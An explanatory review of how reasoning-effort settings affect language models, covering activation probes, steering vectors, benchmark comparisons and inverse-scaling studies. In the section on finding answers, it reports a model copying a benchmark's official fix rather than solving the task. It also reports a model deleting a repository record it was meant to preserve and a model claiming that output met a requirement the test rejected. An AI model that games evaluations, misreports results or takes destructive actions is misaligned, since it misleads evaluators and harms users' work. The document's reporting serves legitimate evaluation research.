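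Guiomar and colleagues also measured how many correct answers the models lost by choosing uninformative tests and how many they lost by drawing poor conclusions. High effort reduced the loss from poor conclusions by an average of 10.9 percentage points, but the loss from uninformative tests by only 3.0. Yet gpt-oss-20b at high effort wrote about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens in each testing round and only 2,000 to 5,000 for the final decision. The researchers argue that more computation can't by itself explain the improvement, because testing received more tokens but improved less.

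This argument has some force, but it assumes that a token helps about as much in one part as in the other. Adding up the evidence follows a clear procedure, and a few thousand tokens may be enough to complete it. Deciding what to test next may gain less from extra tokens. The improvements are also averages over eight models, while the token counts come from one. For gpt-oss-20b alone, the loss from poor testing fell by about half, from 11.5 points to 5.7, so the contrast was less extreme than in the average.

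### What the activations showed

Guiomar and colleagues then recorded the activations of gpt-oss-20b during 50 games at each effort level. For each round and each of the model's 24 layers, they averaged the activations over the last five tokens of the trace. They used these averages to train probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions that predict some fact from a model's activations, in this case which button the model chose.

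The probes worked well at both effort levels, with an R² above 0.8 on games not used in training. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The best results came from early and middle layers.

The researchers also ran a "swapped control", training a probe on low-effort games and testing it on high-effort games, then doing the reverse. R² fell to around zero or below in every layer. They conclude that the model represents its choice differently at each effort level. If so, that would be good evidence that effort changes more than the length of the trace.

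The swapped control supports the narrower conclusion that a probe that works at one effort level doesn't work at the other. R² is sensitive to any overall shift in the activations. Suppose high effort adds the same amount to every activation, whichever button the model chooses. The transferred probe could then have an R² of zero because all its predictions would be off, even if the model still represented the four choices in the same way relative to each other. A different effort line in the prompt, or different wording at the end of the trace, might cause such a shift.

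The probes may also be detecting a letter that the model has just written. The low-effort trace for the 15-round game ends with "Return C", and the high-effort trace ends by stating that the answer is "A". If most traces end like this, the last five tokens contain the letter that the probe is meant to predict, which would explain why the probes did well in such early layers. The failed transfer counts somewhat against this explanation, since the answer letter would appear at both effort levels, but an overall shift between the levels could hide what they have in common.

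Finally, the researchers followed the activations through a single game. For each button, they computed the average activations at layer 1 when the model chose that button. They then checked which of the four averages the activations were closest to in each round. The evidence was identical at both effort levels, favouring C until about round 11 and A afterwards. At high effort, the activations stayed closest to C's average until round 12, briefly passed near B's, and were closest to A's from round 14 onwards. At low effort, they stayed near C's average for the whole game.

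This matches the fitted parameters well, because the model acted on the new evidence at high effort and stuck with its first impression at low effort. However, it is only one game, which the researchers present as an example. The brief move to B is hard to read as a change of belief, because the evidence never favoured B. If this is the game in the table above, as the switch from C to A at round 11 suggests, B was the only button available in round 13. In that case, the activations may partly reflect which button the model was about to press. Guiomar and colleagues describe the analysis as correlational, and they did not alter the activations to see whether the choice changed.

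### Steering the length of the trace

Other researchers have altered activations directly, using a method called steering. They add a chosen vector (a list of numbers, one for each activation in a layer) to that layer's activations while the model runs, and observe whether the model's behaviour changes.

In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict the length of a reasoning trace before the model had written any of it. The probes used the activations at the marker that opens the trace, and were trained on maths problems of five difficulty levels. The correlation between predicted and actual length was above 0.8 for several models. The researchers interpret this as planning, but the probes might instead be detecting the subject or difficulty of the problem, which would be enough to make a fair guess at the length.

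The steering experiment is stronger evidence. Sheng and colleagues subtracted the average activations for the easiest problems from the average for each harder level. The four resulting vectors pointed in almost exactly the same direction and were longer for harder problems. The researchers averaged them into a single vector r and added a multiple of it to the activations h:

h′ = h + λr

The model wrote shorter traces and usually got fewer answers right when λ was negative, and it wrote longer traces when λ was positive. The length of the final answer didn't change, so the vector affected the trace specifically. Moderate positive steering raised average accuracy by 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the model, and stronger steering didn't help further or made results worse. The largest gain on any benchmark was 5.8 points on AIME 2024, which is less than two of its 30 questions.

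Much of the effect came from a change in how likely the model was to write the marker that ends the trace. Positive steering lowered this probability, and negative steering raised it. The vector had a much smaller effect on the end-of-text marker and on randomly chosen tokens, although it also affected some words associated with reasoning. Much of what looks like "thinking harder" in these models may therefore be a lower chance of stopping at each point.

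Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, found a way to change the style of the reasoning as well. They noticed that the shortest traces of a small DeepSeek model tended to open with "To" or "First", and the longest with "Okay" or "Alright". When they forced the trace to begin with "To", the model wrote a direct, step-by-step solution instead of a trace full of planning and checking. It used 5.4 times fewer tokens and kept 60% of its original accuracy. A larger model used 3.3 times fewer tokens and kept 68%.

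Lin and colleagues then collected pairs of fast and slow traces for the same problems and extracted the main direction in which their activations differed. Steering the model towards "slow" made it check and backtrack more within each step, and steering it towards "fast" made its derivations terse. Slowing the model down raised accuracy by an average of 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. Speeding it up gave accuracy 8 to 11 points higher than cutting a longer trace off at a similar length.

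The two vectors differ because the researchers built them from different contrasts. Sheng and colleagues compared activations on easy and hard problems before the trace began, while Lin and colleagues compared activations on two styles of text, so it isn't surprising that their vector changes style. Both experiments show that changing a model's activations can control how long it reasons, but neither used the low, medium and high settings that companies offer. The missing step is to compute the average difference between high-effort and low-effort activations on the same problems, subtract it while the model runs at high effort, and see whether it then reasons as it does at low effort.

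### Separating the path from its length

Activations also differ between short and long traces when nobody intervenes. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Exploiting the Inherent Efficiency within Large Reasoning Models*, sampled eight responses to each of 7,500 maths problems and compared the shortest correct trace with the longest correct one. The activations at the last reasoning step fell into visibly different regions for the two groups, at every difficulty level and in every layer plotted.

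The text also differed in composition. On the hardest problems, one DeepSeek model used about 3,000 tokens in its shortest correct traces and over 6,000 in its longest. The word "wait" appeared an average of 10.9 times in the short traces and 33.7 times in the long ones. Since the number of "waits" tripled while the length roughly doubled, the long traces contained a larger share of second thoughts.

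The difference in activations is harder to interpret. The activations at token 6,000 follow twice as much text as those at token 3,000, and that alone could separate the two groups. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B's accuracy and a measure of variation in its activations were both higher with thinking mode on. But the output was also much longer, so this comparison can't show that the model was doing a different kind of computation either.

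Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, tried to remove the effect of length. They treated the activations at successive tokens as points on a path and measured how direct the path was:

directness = distance from first point to last ÷ total length of path

A perfectly straight path scores 1, but other paths tend to score lower simply because they are longer. For example, if every step goes in a random direction, the distance from the start grows only with the square root of the number of steps. A path of 100 steps then has a directness of about 0.1, and a path of 10,000 steps has a directness of about 0.01. A model that writes more on hard problems will therefore appear to take a less direct path on them, even if nothing else about its computation has changed.

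The researchers estimated how much of each score trace length could explain, subtracted that part, and correlated the remainder with problem difficulty. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families, on 500 problems in each of three subjects. The corrected correlations were as follows.

| Subject | Reasoning models (median) | Ordinary models (median) |
|---|---|---|
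| Competitive programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | +0.26 | +0.24 |

As programming problems got harder, the reasoning models' paths seemed to become less direct before the correction (a correlation of −0.73), but after it they became more direct than their length would predict (+0.41). The ordinary models showed almost no relationship. This is fair evidence that the reasoning models' training changed more than the length of their output on programming problems. The gap between the two kinds of model was small in mathematics and almost disappeared on the logic puzzles, so the paper's title overstates the results.

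The size of the gap in programming also depends on how the researchers correct for length, although the gap remained under all four methods they tried. They found no causal explanation for the gap. When they steered the models along the direction that encodes difficulty, the shape of the path didn't change in proportion.

The comparison is between models with different weights, so it can't show what happens when a user changes the effort setting of one model. But its method applies directly to that case. High effort lengthens traces on many problems, and the added length alone will change any measure of their path through the activations. A study of gpt-oss at its three effort levels would need the same correction for length before it could attribute a difference in the path to a different kind of reasoning.

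### What a probe may be reading

A probe that appears to detect a way of reasoning can instead be detecting something else, such as length. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained probes to tell whether Qwen3-14B was working on a deductive, inductive or abductive problem (one that asks for the best explanation of some observations). The probes at layer 32 of 40 were right every time.

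However, each type of problem came from its own dataset, with its own vocabulary and layout. The abductive questions offered two options and the others offered four. When the researchers removed everything a linear model could predict from the dataset's identity, the number of options and the response length, the probes' accuracy fell from 100% to about 33.5%. Guessing would give 33.3%.

Their conclusion that the separation comes entirely from format is too strong, because every deductive problem came from one dataset, every inductive problem from another and every abductive problem from a third. Removing information about the dataset therefore also removes information about the type of reasoning, so accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model reasoned differently about each type. The experiment shows that perfect accuracy on data of this kind is not evidence of separate ways of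 reasoning, but it can't show that the model has only one.

Sahoo and colleagues also steered the model from one type of reasoning towards another and compared the effect with that of 20 random vectors of the same size. Five of the random vectors had at least as much effect as the chosen one. Any steering study needs this check, because a large enough disturbance will change a model's behaviour in some way. General disruption is a less likely explanation for the trace-length results, because in Sheng and colleagues' experiments adding the vector lengthened the trace and subtracting it shortened the trace by increasing amounts.

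A probe could tell low effort from high effort without detecting any difference in how the model reasons. The most obvious signal is the setting itself, because the prompt of a gpt-oss model contains the word "low" or "high" and later tokens can draw on it. A probe could also pick up differences in the text of the trace, whatever the setting.

Researchers could separate these influences by placing the same finished trace after a low-effort prompt and after a high-effort prompt, then comparing the activations token by token. Any difference would come from the effort line, and they could then use steering to test whether that difference affects what the model writes next. Guiomar and colleagues held the evidence in the game constant but let the traces differ, so their comparison can't separate the effect of the setting from the effect of the text the model wrote under it.

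## Whether higher effort gives better answers

For most users, a higher effort setting improves a model's thinking if the model solves more problems with the same weights, prompt and tools. This definition ignores what happens inside the model and requires only a set of problems and a way to mark the answers, so people have tested far more models this way than with probes and steering.

### One model at five levels

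OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and has since replaced it with GPT-6.2 Astra. The testing company Artificial Analysis ran the September model at five effort levels on its Intelligence Index, which combines tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists these results:

| Effort | Index score | Output tokens for the whole index | Minutes per task |
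|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 |
| Xhigh | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 |

Raising the effort setting from low to medium added nine points and used about 77% more tokens, but going from high to max added two points and more than doubled the number of tokens.

The highest effort setting isn't always the best. Artificial Analysis gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 43 at medium, 47 at high, 50 at xhigh and 49 at max. The one-point drop from xhigh to max could easily be noise, but the extra tokens at max produced no visible improvement. On Vending-Bench, a simulation of running a vending-machine business, Claude Fable 5 did best at high effort, according to a correction in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

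Higher effort can also improve open-ended work. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports a test of professional tasks that rates models the way chess federations rate players. Opus 5 was rated 1,470 at medium effort and 1,720 at max. Under the usual rating formula, the max version would win about four out of five comparisons with the medium version. The score covers presentation as well as correctness and analysis, so some of that lead may come from better presentation.

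How much effort helps also depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to its task. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. The organisation behind it, ARC Prize, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and reports the scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

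| Effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Provider Adapter harness, the model nearly solved all of these games with reasoning set to none, although the standard results alone would suggest that the games demand a lot of reasoning effort. In the standard harness, high effort may have helped mainly by letting the model work out again what it had failed to write down, or by improving its notes. The Provider Adapter results can't show whether higher effort would help on harder games, because scores this close to 100% leave little room for improvement.

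Higher effort was also cheaper in the standard harness. The run cost $38,166 at low effort and $26,098 at max, probably because the model needed fewer requests when it played better.

### Eight models on four benchmarks

Sun and colleagues, whose software-repair results came up earlier, ran the most thorough comparison. They tested eight models, changing only the effort level and keeping the tasks, prompts and harness fixed for each model. Two of the four benchmarks, AIME 2026 (30 maths problems) and GPQA Diamond (198 science questions), need a single response. At every effort level, the models attempted each maths problem ten times and each science question four times. The other two benchmarks are agentic. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer, and the researchers used 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. The models attempted each agentic task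 once per level.

On GPQA Diamond, all eight models did better at the highest reasoning level tested than at the lowest. Inkling gained the most, from 65.3% to 87.9%. The same comparison gave less uniform results on the other benchmarks. The SWE-Bench Pro column uses the corrected version of the benchmark, which hides the official solutions.

| Model | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Bench Pro, corrected |
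|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% → 96.7% | 49.4% → 70.8% | 47.7% → 56.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.7% → 97.0% | 65.2% → 74.2% | 50.0% → 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.7% → 99.7% | 76.4% → 82.0% | 59.1% → 59.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.3% → 97.3% | 57.3% → 75.3% | 56.8% → 50.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 86.3% → 90.7% | 71.9% → 71.9% | 54.5% → 43.2% |
| Inkling | 77.7% → 94.3% | 31.5% → 37.1% | 25.0% → 54.5% |
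| Kimi K3 | 65.7% → 90.7% | 77.5% → 73.0% | 54.5% → 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96.3% → 95.3% | 56.2% → 69.7% | 54.5% → 72.7% |

In mathematics, the models with the most room to improve gained the most, while Sol and DeepSeek V4 Flash already scored near the top at low effort. The software-repair scores are much noisier. One task out of 44 is worth 2.3 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for a score of 59.1% runs from 44% to 72%. The drops for Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.2 are therefore weak evidence that high effort made them worse.

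Some failures at high effort may also come from the tests' rules, which penalise a model that reaches the right answer slowly. On SWE-Bench Pro, a run that passes but costs more than five dollars counts as a failure. Terminal-Bench has a time limit for each task.

Models sometimes did better with reasoning off than at low effort, as in the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness. Sonnet 5 solved 75.3% of the Terminal-Bench tasks with thinking off and 57.3% at low effort. A model can still take more steps with reasoning off. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every level, it averaged 21.5 calls per task with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, and running it with reasoning off cost 4.58 times as much.

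### Gains that hide losses

An accuracy score counts how many tasks a model solved, but doesn't show which ones. Let S₁ be the set of tasks that the model solves at a lower effort level and S₂ the set that it solves at a higher one. The change in the total is

|S₂| − |S₁| = |S₂ \ S₁| − |S₁ \ S₂|

where S₂ \ S₁ contains the tasks solved only at the higher level and S₁ \ S₂ those solved only at the lower level. A positive total is compatible with many losses. When Inkling went from low to medium on GPQA Diamond, it solved 16 more questions overall. It gained 21 and lost five, failing all four medium-effort attempts at questions that it had solved at least once at low effort.

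Raising the effort level can also make a model fail more tasks than it newly solves. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five more tasks at xhigh than it had at high but failed eight that it had previously solved, so its total fell from 76 to 73. All eight models failed at least one Terminal-Bench task at their highest effort level that they had solved at their lowest.

These losses may be due to chance rather than to the model abandoning good answers by thinking too much, because a model's results vary from run to run even at one setting. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 40 tasks at either effort level. With one run per level, the chance that it solves a given task at the lower level and fails it at the higher one is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. On average, the comparison will show 6.4 losses and 6.4 gains even though effort made no difference. Repeating the attempts reduces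 this problem but doesn't remove it, since a model with a 50% chance of solving a task will fail four attempts in a row one time in 16.

Sun and colleagues are careful to call the losses observed reversals. They checked them against DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long software tasks whose makers had released four runs per task at each effort level. Even when they counted a task as lost only if all four runs failed, every model lost at least one task at every step up in effort. Sonnet 5 gained seven tasks and lost 12 between high and xhigh. But they found that such reversals occurred at rates comparable to chance.

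So the losses are not evidence that high effort makes a model less able to do particular tasks. Running a task at higher effort is in effect a new random attempt with a somewhat better chance of success. The losses still matter to someone who runs a task only once, because the model may fail at the higher setting on a task it would have solved at the lower one.

### Finding the answer instead of working it out

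A higher score can come from a change of method that has little to do with solving the problem. For example, as described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol read the official fix far more often at xhigh effort than at low effort on the original SWE-Bench Pro.

In one task from a library catalogue project, Sol with reasoning off fixed the fault using the bug report and the code. At xhigh, it did the same work, then searched the project's history, found the official fix, and overwrote its own file with the official one. It ran the tests that came with the fix and confirmed that the two files matched exactly. Both versions passed, but the xhigh run took 27 calls and cost $1.00, compared with 15 calls and $0.19 with reasoning off.

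The difference between scores on the original and corrected benchmarks shows how much the official fixes had contributed. On the original, Sol's score rose from 61.4% at low effort to 77.3% at xhigh, but on the corrected version it was 59.1% at both levels. Luna's gain from higher effort shrank from 45.5 percentage points to 9.1. At their highest effort level, all eight models scored 11.4 to 29.5 points lower on the corrected version, and the drop was statistically significant for five.

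The corrected version's limits on internet access may also have removed some legitimate help, such as online documentation. Retrieval doesn't explain all the gains from higher effort, since Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash still gained 16 points or more on the corrected tasks. But Sol's gains on the original benchmark seem to have come largely from searching more thoroughly. An employee who finds an existing fix has done well, but finding one isn't the programming ability the benchmark is supposed to measure.

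Models also check their work more at higher effort, but this doesn't reliably change the result either. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest effort settings, the average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. On tasks that it failed at both settings, the average rose from 4.3 to 5.5. In a DNA-design task, Sol passed at low effort. At its highest effort, it reported that its output met a numerical requirement, but the benchmark's test rejected the output. When GLM-5.2 had to remove sensitive material from a code repository, it checked more at maximum effort, but it also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a record that it was supposed to preserve. A model can only check its work against its own understanding of the task, so more checking doesn't help when that understanding is wrong.

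### Paying for effort that a task may not need

To estimate how much effort is wasted, Sun and colleagues looked at tasks that a model solved at every effort level. Depending on the model and benchmark, these tasks cost up to 42 times as much on average at the highest level as at the lowest, though the ratio was typically smaller. For Sol on the original SWE-Bench Pro, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low to $1.24 at xhigh. Much of the increase came from the model making more calls, 28.4 instead of 14.7, because the provider also charges for rereading the accumulated conversation at each call.

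The user's waiting time can cost more than the tokens. Valued at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour, it raises the total cost of the $1.24 task to $4.62. This assumes the user does nothing else while the model works, which is often untrue.

The "solved at every level" group makes high effort look somewhat more wasteful than it is, because on AIME and GPQA a problem counted as solved if at least one attempt was correct. A problem that a model solved in one of ten attempts at low effort and all ten at high effort would be in the group, even though high effort made the model far more reliable.

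Sun and colleagues compare reasoning effort to what economists call a credence good, something buyers can't be sure they needed, even afterwards. After a car repair, for example, the owner can see that the car runs but not whether it needed the new part. A user who gets a correct answer at high effort doesn't know whether low effort would have produced it. Many providers also hide the raw trace, so the user can't inspect the reasoning they paid for.

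The comparison with a car owner fits a single request better than a company with thousands of similar jobs, because the company can run a sample at two effort levels and measure the difference, which a car owner can't do with one car. The researchers also want providers to make reasoning charges verifiable, so that customers could confirm that the model generated the tokens on the bill. But an accurate bill can still include reasoning that the task didn't need.

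The researchers also showed each model the task description and asked it to choose the lowest effort level that would still solve the task. This had no consistent advantage over choosing a level at random, possibly because the difficulty of an agentic task often becomes clear only after the work has begun.

Escalation worked better. The model first tries the task at its lowest reasoning level, then starts again at the highest only if an outside check finds that the first attempt failed. Compared with always using the highest level, this cut the median cost across models by 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA and 15.5% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, Sol's success rate rose from 83.0% to 88.6% while its cost fell by 17.4%. Escalation cost more for four of the eight models on that benchmark, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose cost rose by 88.3%.

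The improvement in success is less impressive than it sounds. Sun and colleagues reconstructed escalation from runs they already had, counting a task as solved if either attempt solved it. The result can't be worse than the high-effort attempt alone, and two attempts will usually beat one. They therefore used the DeepSWE runs to compare different pairs of attempts, with the second attempt taking place only if the first failed:

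| First attempt, then retry | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Low, then low | 59.6%, $1.69 per task | 2.8%, $0.03 per task |
| Low, then xhigh | 76.8%, $3.80 per task | 57.1%, $0.31 per task |
| Xhigh, then xhigh | 79.9%, $6.04 per task | 70.6%, $0.43 per task |

For Sol, escalation got most of the benefit of two xhigh attempts at 63% of the cost. For Luna, the first attempt almost always failed, so escalation was effectively a single xhigh attempt. The table is also some of the clearest evidence that effort can matter a great deal, since Luna went from 2.8% in the top row to 70.6% in the bottom row, and both rows allow two attempts.

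Raising the effort setting only when an answer fails requires a reliable way to check answers. Software tests can provide one, but checking an answer to an AIME problem essentially requires already knowing the correct answer. Someone asking for legal analysis or a business plan usually has no comparable check.

### Tasks where longer reasoning can hurt

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks to look for inverse scaling, a pattern in which additional reasoning makes a model perform worse. In the simplest task, the model must say how many fruits there are, and the answer is always two. The prompt mentions an apple and an orange, along with up to five irrelevant statements about probability or snippets of computer code.

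The researchers varied reasoning length in two ways. In the "controlled" version, they prompted Claude and the open-weight models with phrases such as "think harder" and a number of tokens, and they used the built-in effort levels for OpenAI's models. In the "natural" version, they sampled five responses to each question without mentioning length and ranked them from shortest to longest.

With mathematical distractions, Claude Opus 4 got nearly every question right without reasoning, but only about 85 to 90% with long reasoning. With code as the distraction, its accuracy fell to about 80%. With five mathematical distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest responses to 30% in its longest, but only in the natural version. Models often considered the simple answer in their reasoning traces, then went back to the irrelevant details.

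Familiar wording could also mislead the models. The researchers wrote trivial questions that resembled famous paradoxes. One mentioned a room of people and the chance that two share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Models tried to solve the birthday paradox instead. Adding distractions raised accuracy in the controlled version, most clearly for OpenAI's o3, apparently because they made the paradox harder to recognise.

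A more realistic task asked models to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study had the strongest correlation with real grades, at 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions relied less on study time and more on sleep and stress, which are plausible but weaker predictors. Giving it a few examples of students with their grades largely fixed the problem.

These results are much stronger for some models than for others. Raising o3's effort setting left its accuracy about the same with mathematical distractions and improved it with code distractions. On ordinary arithmetic benchmarks, accuracy did not fall with longer reasoning. On logic-grid puzzles, accuracy fell with longer reasoning for Opus 4, o3 and R1 in the natural version, but results were mixed in the controlled version.

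The natural version is weaker evidence about effort settings, because the model may write a long trace when its attempt is already going wrong. Comparing responses to the same question controls for the question's difficulty, but not for how well each attempt was going. The same problem affects the link between length and accuracy within one setting, discussed in the previous section.

It also affects the closest replication, *Lost in the Noise* (2026), which used the ranking method on a wider range of tasks. Without distractions, longer responses did worse on a test of social bias and a set of hard reasoning problems, but better on questions that combine several facts and on simulated customer service. When the researchers added distracting material, longer responses did worse for every model on every benchmark. This makes it more likely that distraction is the important factor, but it doesn't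 settle whether length causes the errors.

*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) avoids this difficulty by setting the reasoning length through the prompt. Some questions had no determinate answer, and the correct response was to say so. Models did this in 77.1% of trials when told to answer directly, 66.5% at the shortest reasoning length, and 62.1% at the longest. Most of the fall therefore came from asking for reasoning at all, rather than from asking for more of it. Accuracy barely changed on control questions that did have an answer. Telling a model to work through a problem may lead it to treat the problem as solvable.

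Higher effort may not help when a model lacks the knowledge a question requires. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions without letting them look anything up. More reasoning didn't consistently raise accuracy and often produced more false statements, largely because the models attempted more questions that they would otherwise have declined. The paper also argues that computation by a fixed model can't add information about the right answer. If a model never learned someone's date of birth, reasoning won't supply it. But reasoning adds no information in mathematics either, where it helps by working out an answer that the problem already determines. It could likewise help a model retrieve a fact that it has learned but can't produce at once.

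The results on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel, are harder to accept as they stand. The HiToM benchmark uses stories in which characters move objects and deceive one another. Its questions, such as where one character thinks another believes an object is, involve up to four layers of belief. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that o3's accuracy on HiToM fell from 83.8% at its lowest effort level to 69.3% at its highest. Effort made almost no difference on two other benchmarks with fewer layers of belief.

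The researchers attribute the fall to long deliberation, which they think leads models to lose track of perspectives and overwrite good first answers. But they limited output to 2,048 tokens for every model that allowed a limit. At four to five characters per token, that is roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters, the range where Gong and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1's wrong answers cluster. The limit may have cut off many of those responses. If it also applied to o3's hidden reasoning, it would have cut off more answers at high effort.

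The researchers' other results fit this explanation and their own equally well. The smaller Qwen3 model's score rose from 48.1% to 70.6% when software stopped its trace at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, which would also have kept it under the output limit. R1's score rose from 54.9% to 69.1% when it wasn't given the list of answer options. The researchers found that models given the list tended to look for reasons to support particular options instead of following the story. Rerunning the o3 comparison with a much higher output limit would show how much of the fall remains.

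### Which tasks gain

Higher effort helps most when the problem includes the information the model needs and the solution takes many dependent steps. Examples are competition mathematics and long programming jobs in which the model can run the code and see what fails. The model must also have room to improve, which Luna had on DeepSWE but Sol mostly lacked on AIME.

The steps must also start from a correct reading of the problem. *CaveBench* (2026) gave models 200 six-step questions about physical apparatus shown in images. From low to high effort, the score of OpenAI's Sol rose from 59.5% to 74.0%, while that of Google's Gemini fell from 15.5% to 8.0%. *CaveBench* suggests that a model may notice more details at high effort, misread them and build on the mistakes. The effect on Sol also varied by apparatus. Its score rose from 40% to 100% on driven pendulums but fell from 70% to 50% on a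 test of stress patterns in a loaded material. Each of these had only ten questions, so the fall represents two fewer correct answers.

Anthropic's rule of thumb for customers matches much of this. *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* advises raising the effort when the model skipped a file or didn't run the tests, and switching to a more capable model when the current one had the relevant information, clearly tried and still failed. An Anthropic training page adds that lower effort leaves a model's core capabilities intact but removes time spent planning, exploring and checking. It also recommends a newer model at lower effort over an older or smaller one.

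That last advice depends on the task. In the DeepSWE comparison, two attempts with Luna at xhigh solved 70.6% of the tasks for $0.43 each, while two attempts with the more expensive Sol at low solved 59.6% for $1.69. Anyone choosing between models therefore needs to compare them at several effort levels, on tasks like their own.

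## Whether trace length follows the difficulty of the problem

A reasoning model may write a 50-token trace for one problem and a 5,000-token trace for another. The second problem may have required more work, or the model may have learned to write long traces for problems of that kind whether or not it needs to.

Here, a problem's demand is the smallest number of trace tokens with which the model reliably gets it right. A successful trace is roughly that minimum plus a surplus. Length is a fair guide to difficulty if the surplus is small, but if the surplus depends on the topic, the wording or a habit of double-checking, problems of very different difficulty can produce traces of equal length. These two cases are hard to tell apart because a model could learn to write more about problems that look hard, and those usually are hard.

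Evidence from DeepSeek's R1 suggests that trace length follows difficulty only partly. The model's developers report in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that R1 uses fewer tokens on simple tasks than on complex ones but still overthinks some simple questions. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that the model often checks its work several times after reaching the correct answer.

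### Human response times as a yardstick

Timing people is one way to measure a problem's difficulty without relying on the model. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, gave volunteers and reasoning models the same problems and compared the volunteers' response times with the models' token counts. They counted tokens because a model's processing time depends heavily on the hardware. The published version covers seven kinds of problem, including arithmetic, syllogisms and the ARC challenge, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

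Within each kind of problem, the correlation between R1's trace length and human response time averaged 0.57. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), which extends the comparison to content moderation, gives the range as 0.34 to 0.89. Across the seven kinds, the correlation between average trace length and average response time was 0.97. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic took the least effort for both people and models, and ARC took the most.

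The average of 0.57 is more useful than the 0.97, because the 0.97 rests on seven points and almost any measure of difficulty would put short sums at one end and grid puzzles at the other. Squaring 0.57 gives about 0.32, so in a typical task trace length accounts for roughly a third of the variation in response times.

Some of that third may come from reading, since longer questions take people longer to read and give a model more to restate. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), question length alone correlated with response time at 0.67. After the researchers removed the part of response time and trace length that question length could predict, the two were still clearly correlated for gpt-oss-120b, so reading doesn't explain the whole pattern, at least in abductive reasoning.

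### The objection that the models learned to be wordy

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) argued in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* that de Varda and colleagues had assumed a causal link without testing it. They ran gpt-oss-120b on six of the seven tasks, at low, medium and high effort and with no trace. Accuracy changed very little in five of the six tasks. They also compared 12 one-digit and two-digit sums. People took longer over the two-digit sums, but the model wrote about the same number of tokens for both.

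Their explanation is that the training data pair harder problems with longer demonstrations. The model may then reproduce the lengths it saw in training rather than adjust its computation to each problem's difficulty. They also criticise long traces on trivial sums, although the trace they print comes from a different model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B.

The accuracy result is weaker evidence than it seems. De Varda and colleagues found that harder problems go with longer traces, whereas changing the effort setting tests whether longer traces produce better answers. Making someone spend a full minute on 7 + 5 won't make them more accurate, but they would still normally solve it faster than 47 + 85.

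The accuracy result also depends on the tasks. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) stopped Qwen3-14B partway through its traces on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option exam questions, and recorded the option to which the model then gave the highest probability. Accuracy was 50.4% with no trace, 60.0% with up to 512 tokens, 70.8% with up to 2,048 and 76.6% with up to 8,192. Extra length helps on questions like these, even if it does little for short sums.

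The comparison of one-digit and two-digit sums is a suitable test of whether trace length follows difficulty, because it varies the difficulty and measures the length. Its weakness is that it uses only 12 problems.

There is also some evidence against the idea that models copy the lengths of their demonstrations. If they did, a student model that learns by imitating a reasoning model's traces should inherit the match between trace length and human times. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* reports a test of this by Hu, Peng and colleagues. The average correlation was 0.64 for teachers trained with reinforcement learning but 0.34 for their students, even though the students still wrote long traces. Since 0.34 isn't zero, imitation may account for part of the pattern. Students are also often smaller than their teachers, which could itself lower the correlation.

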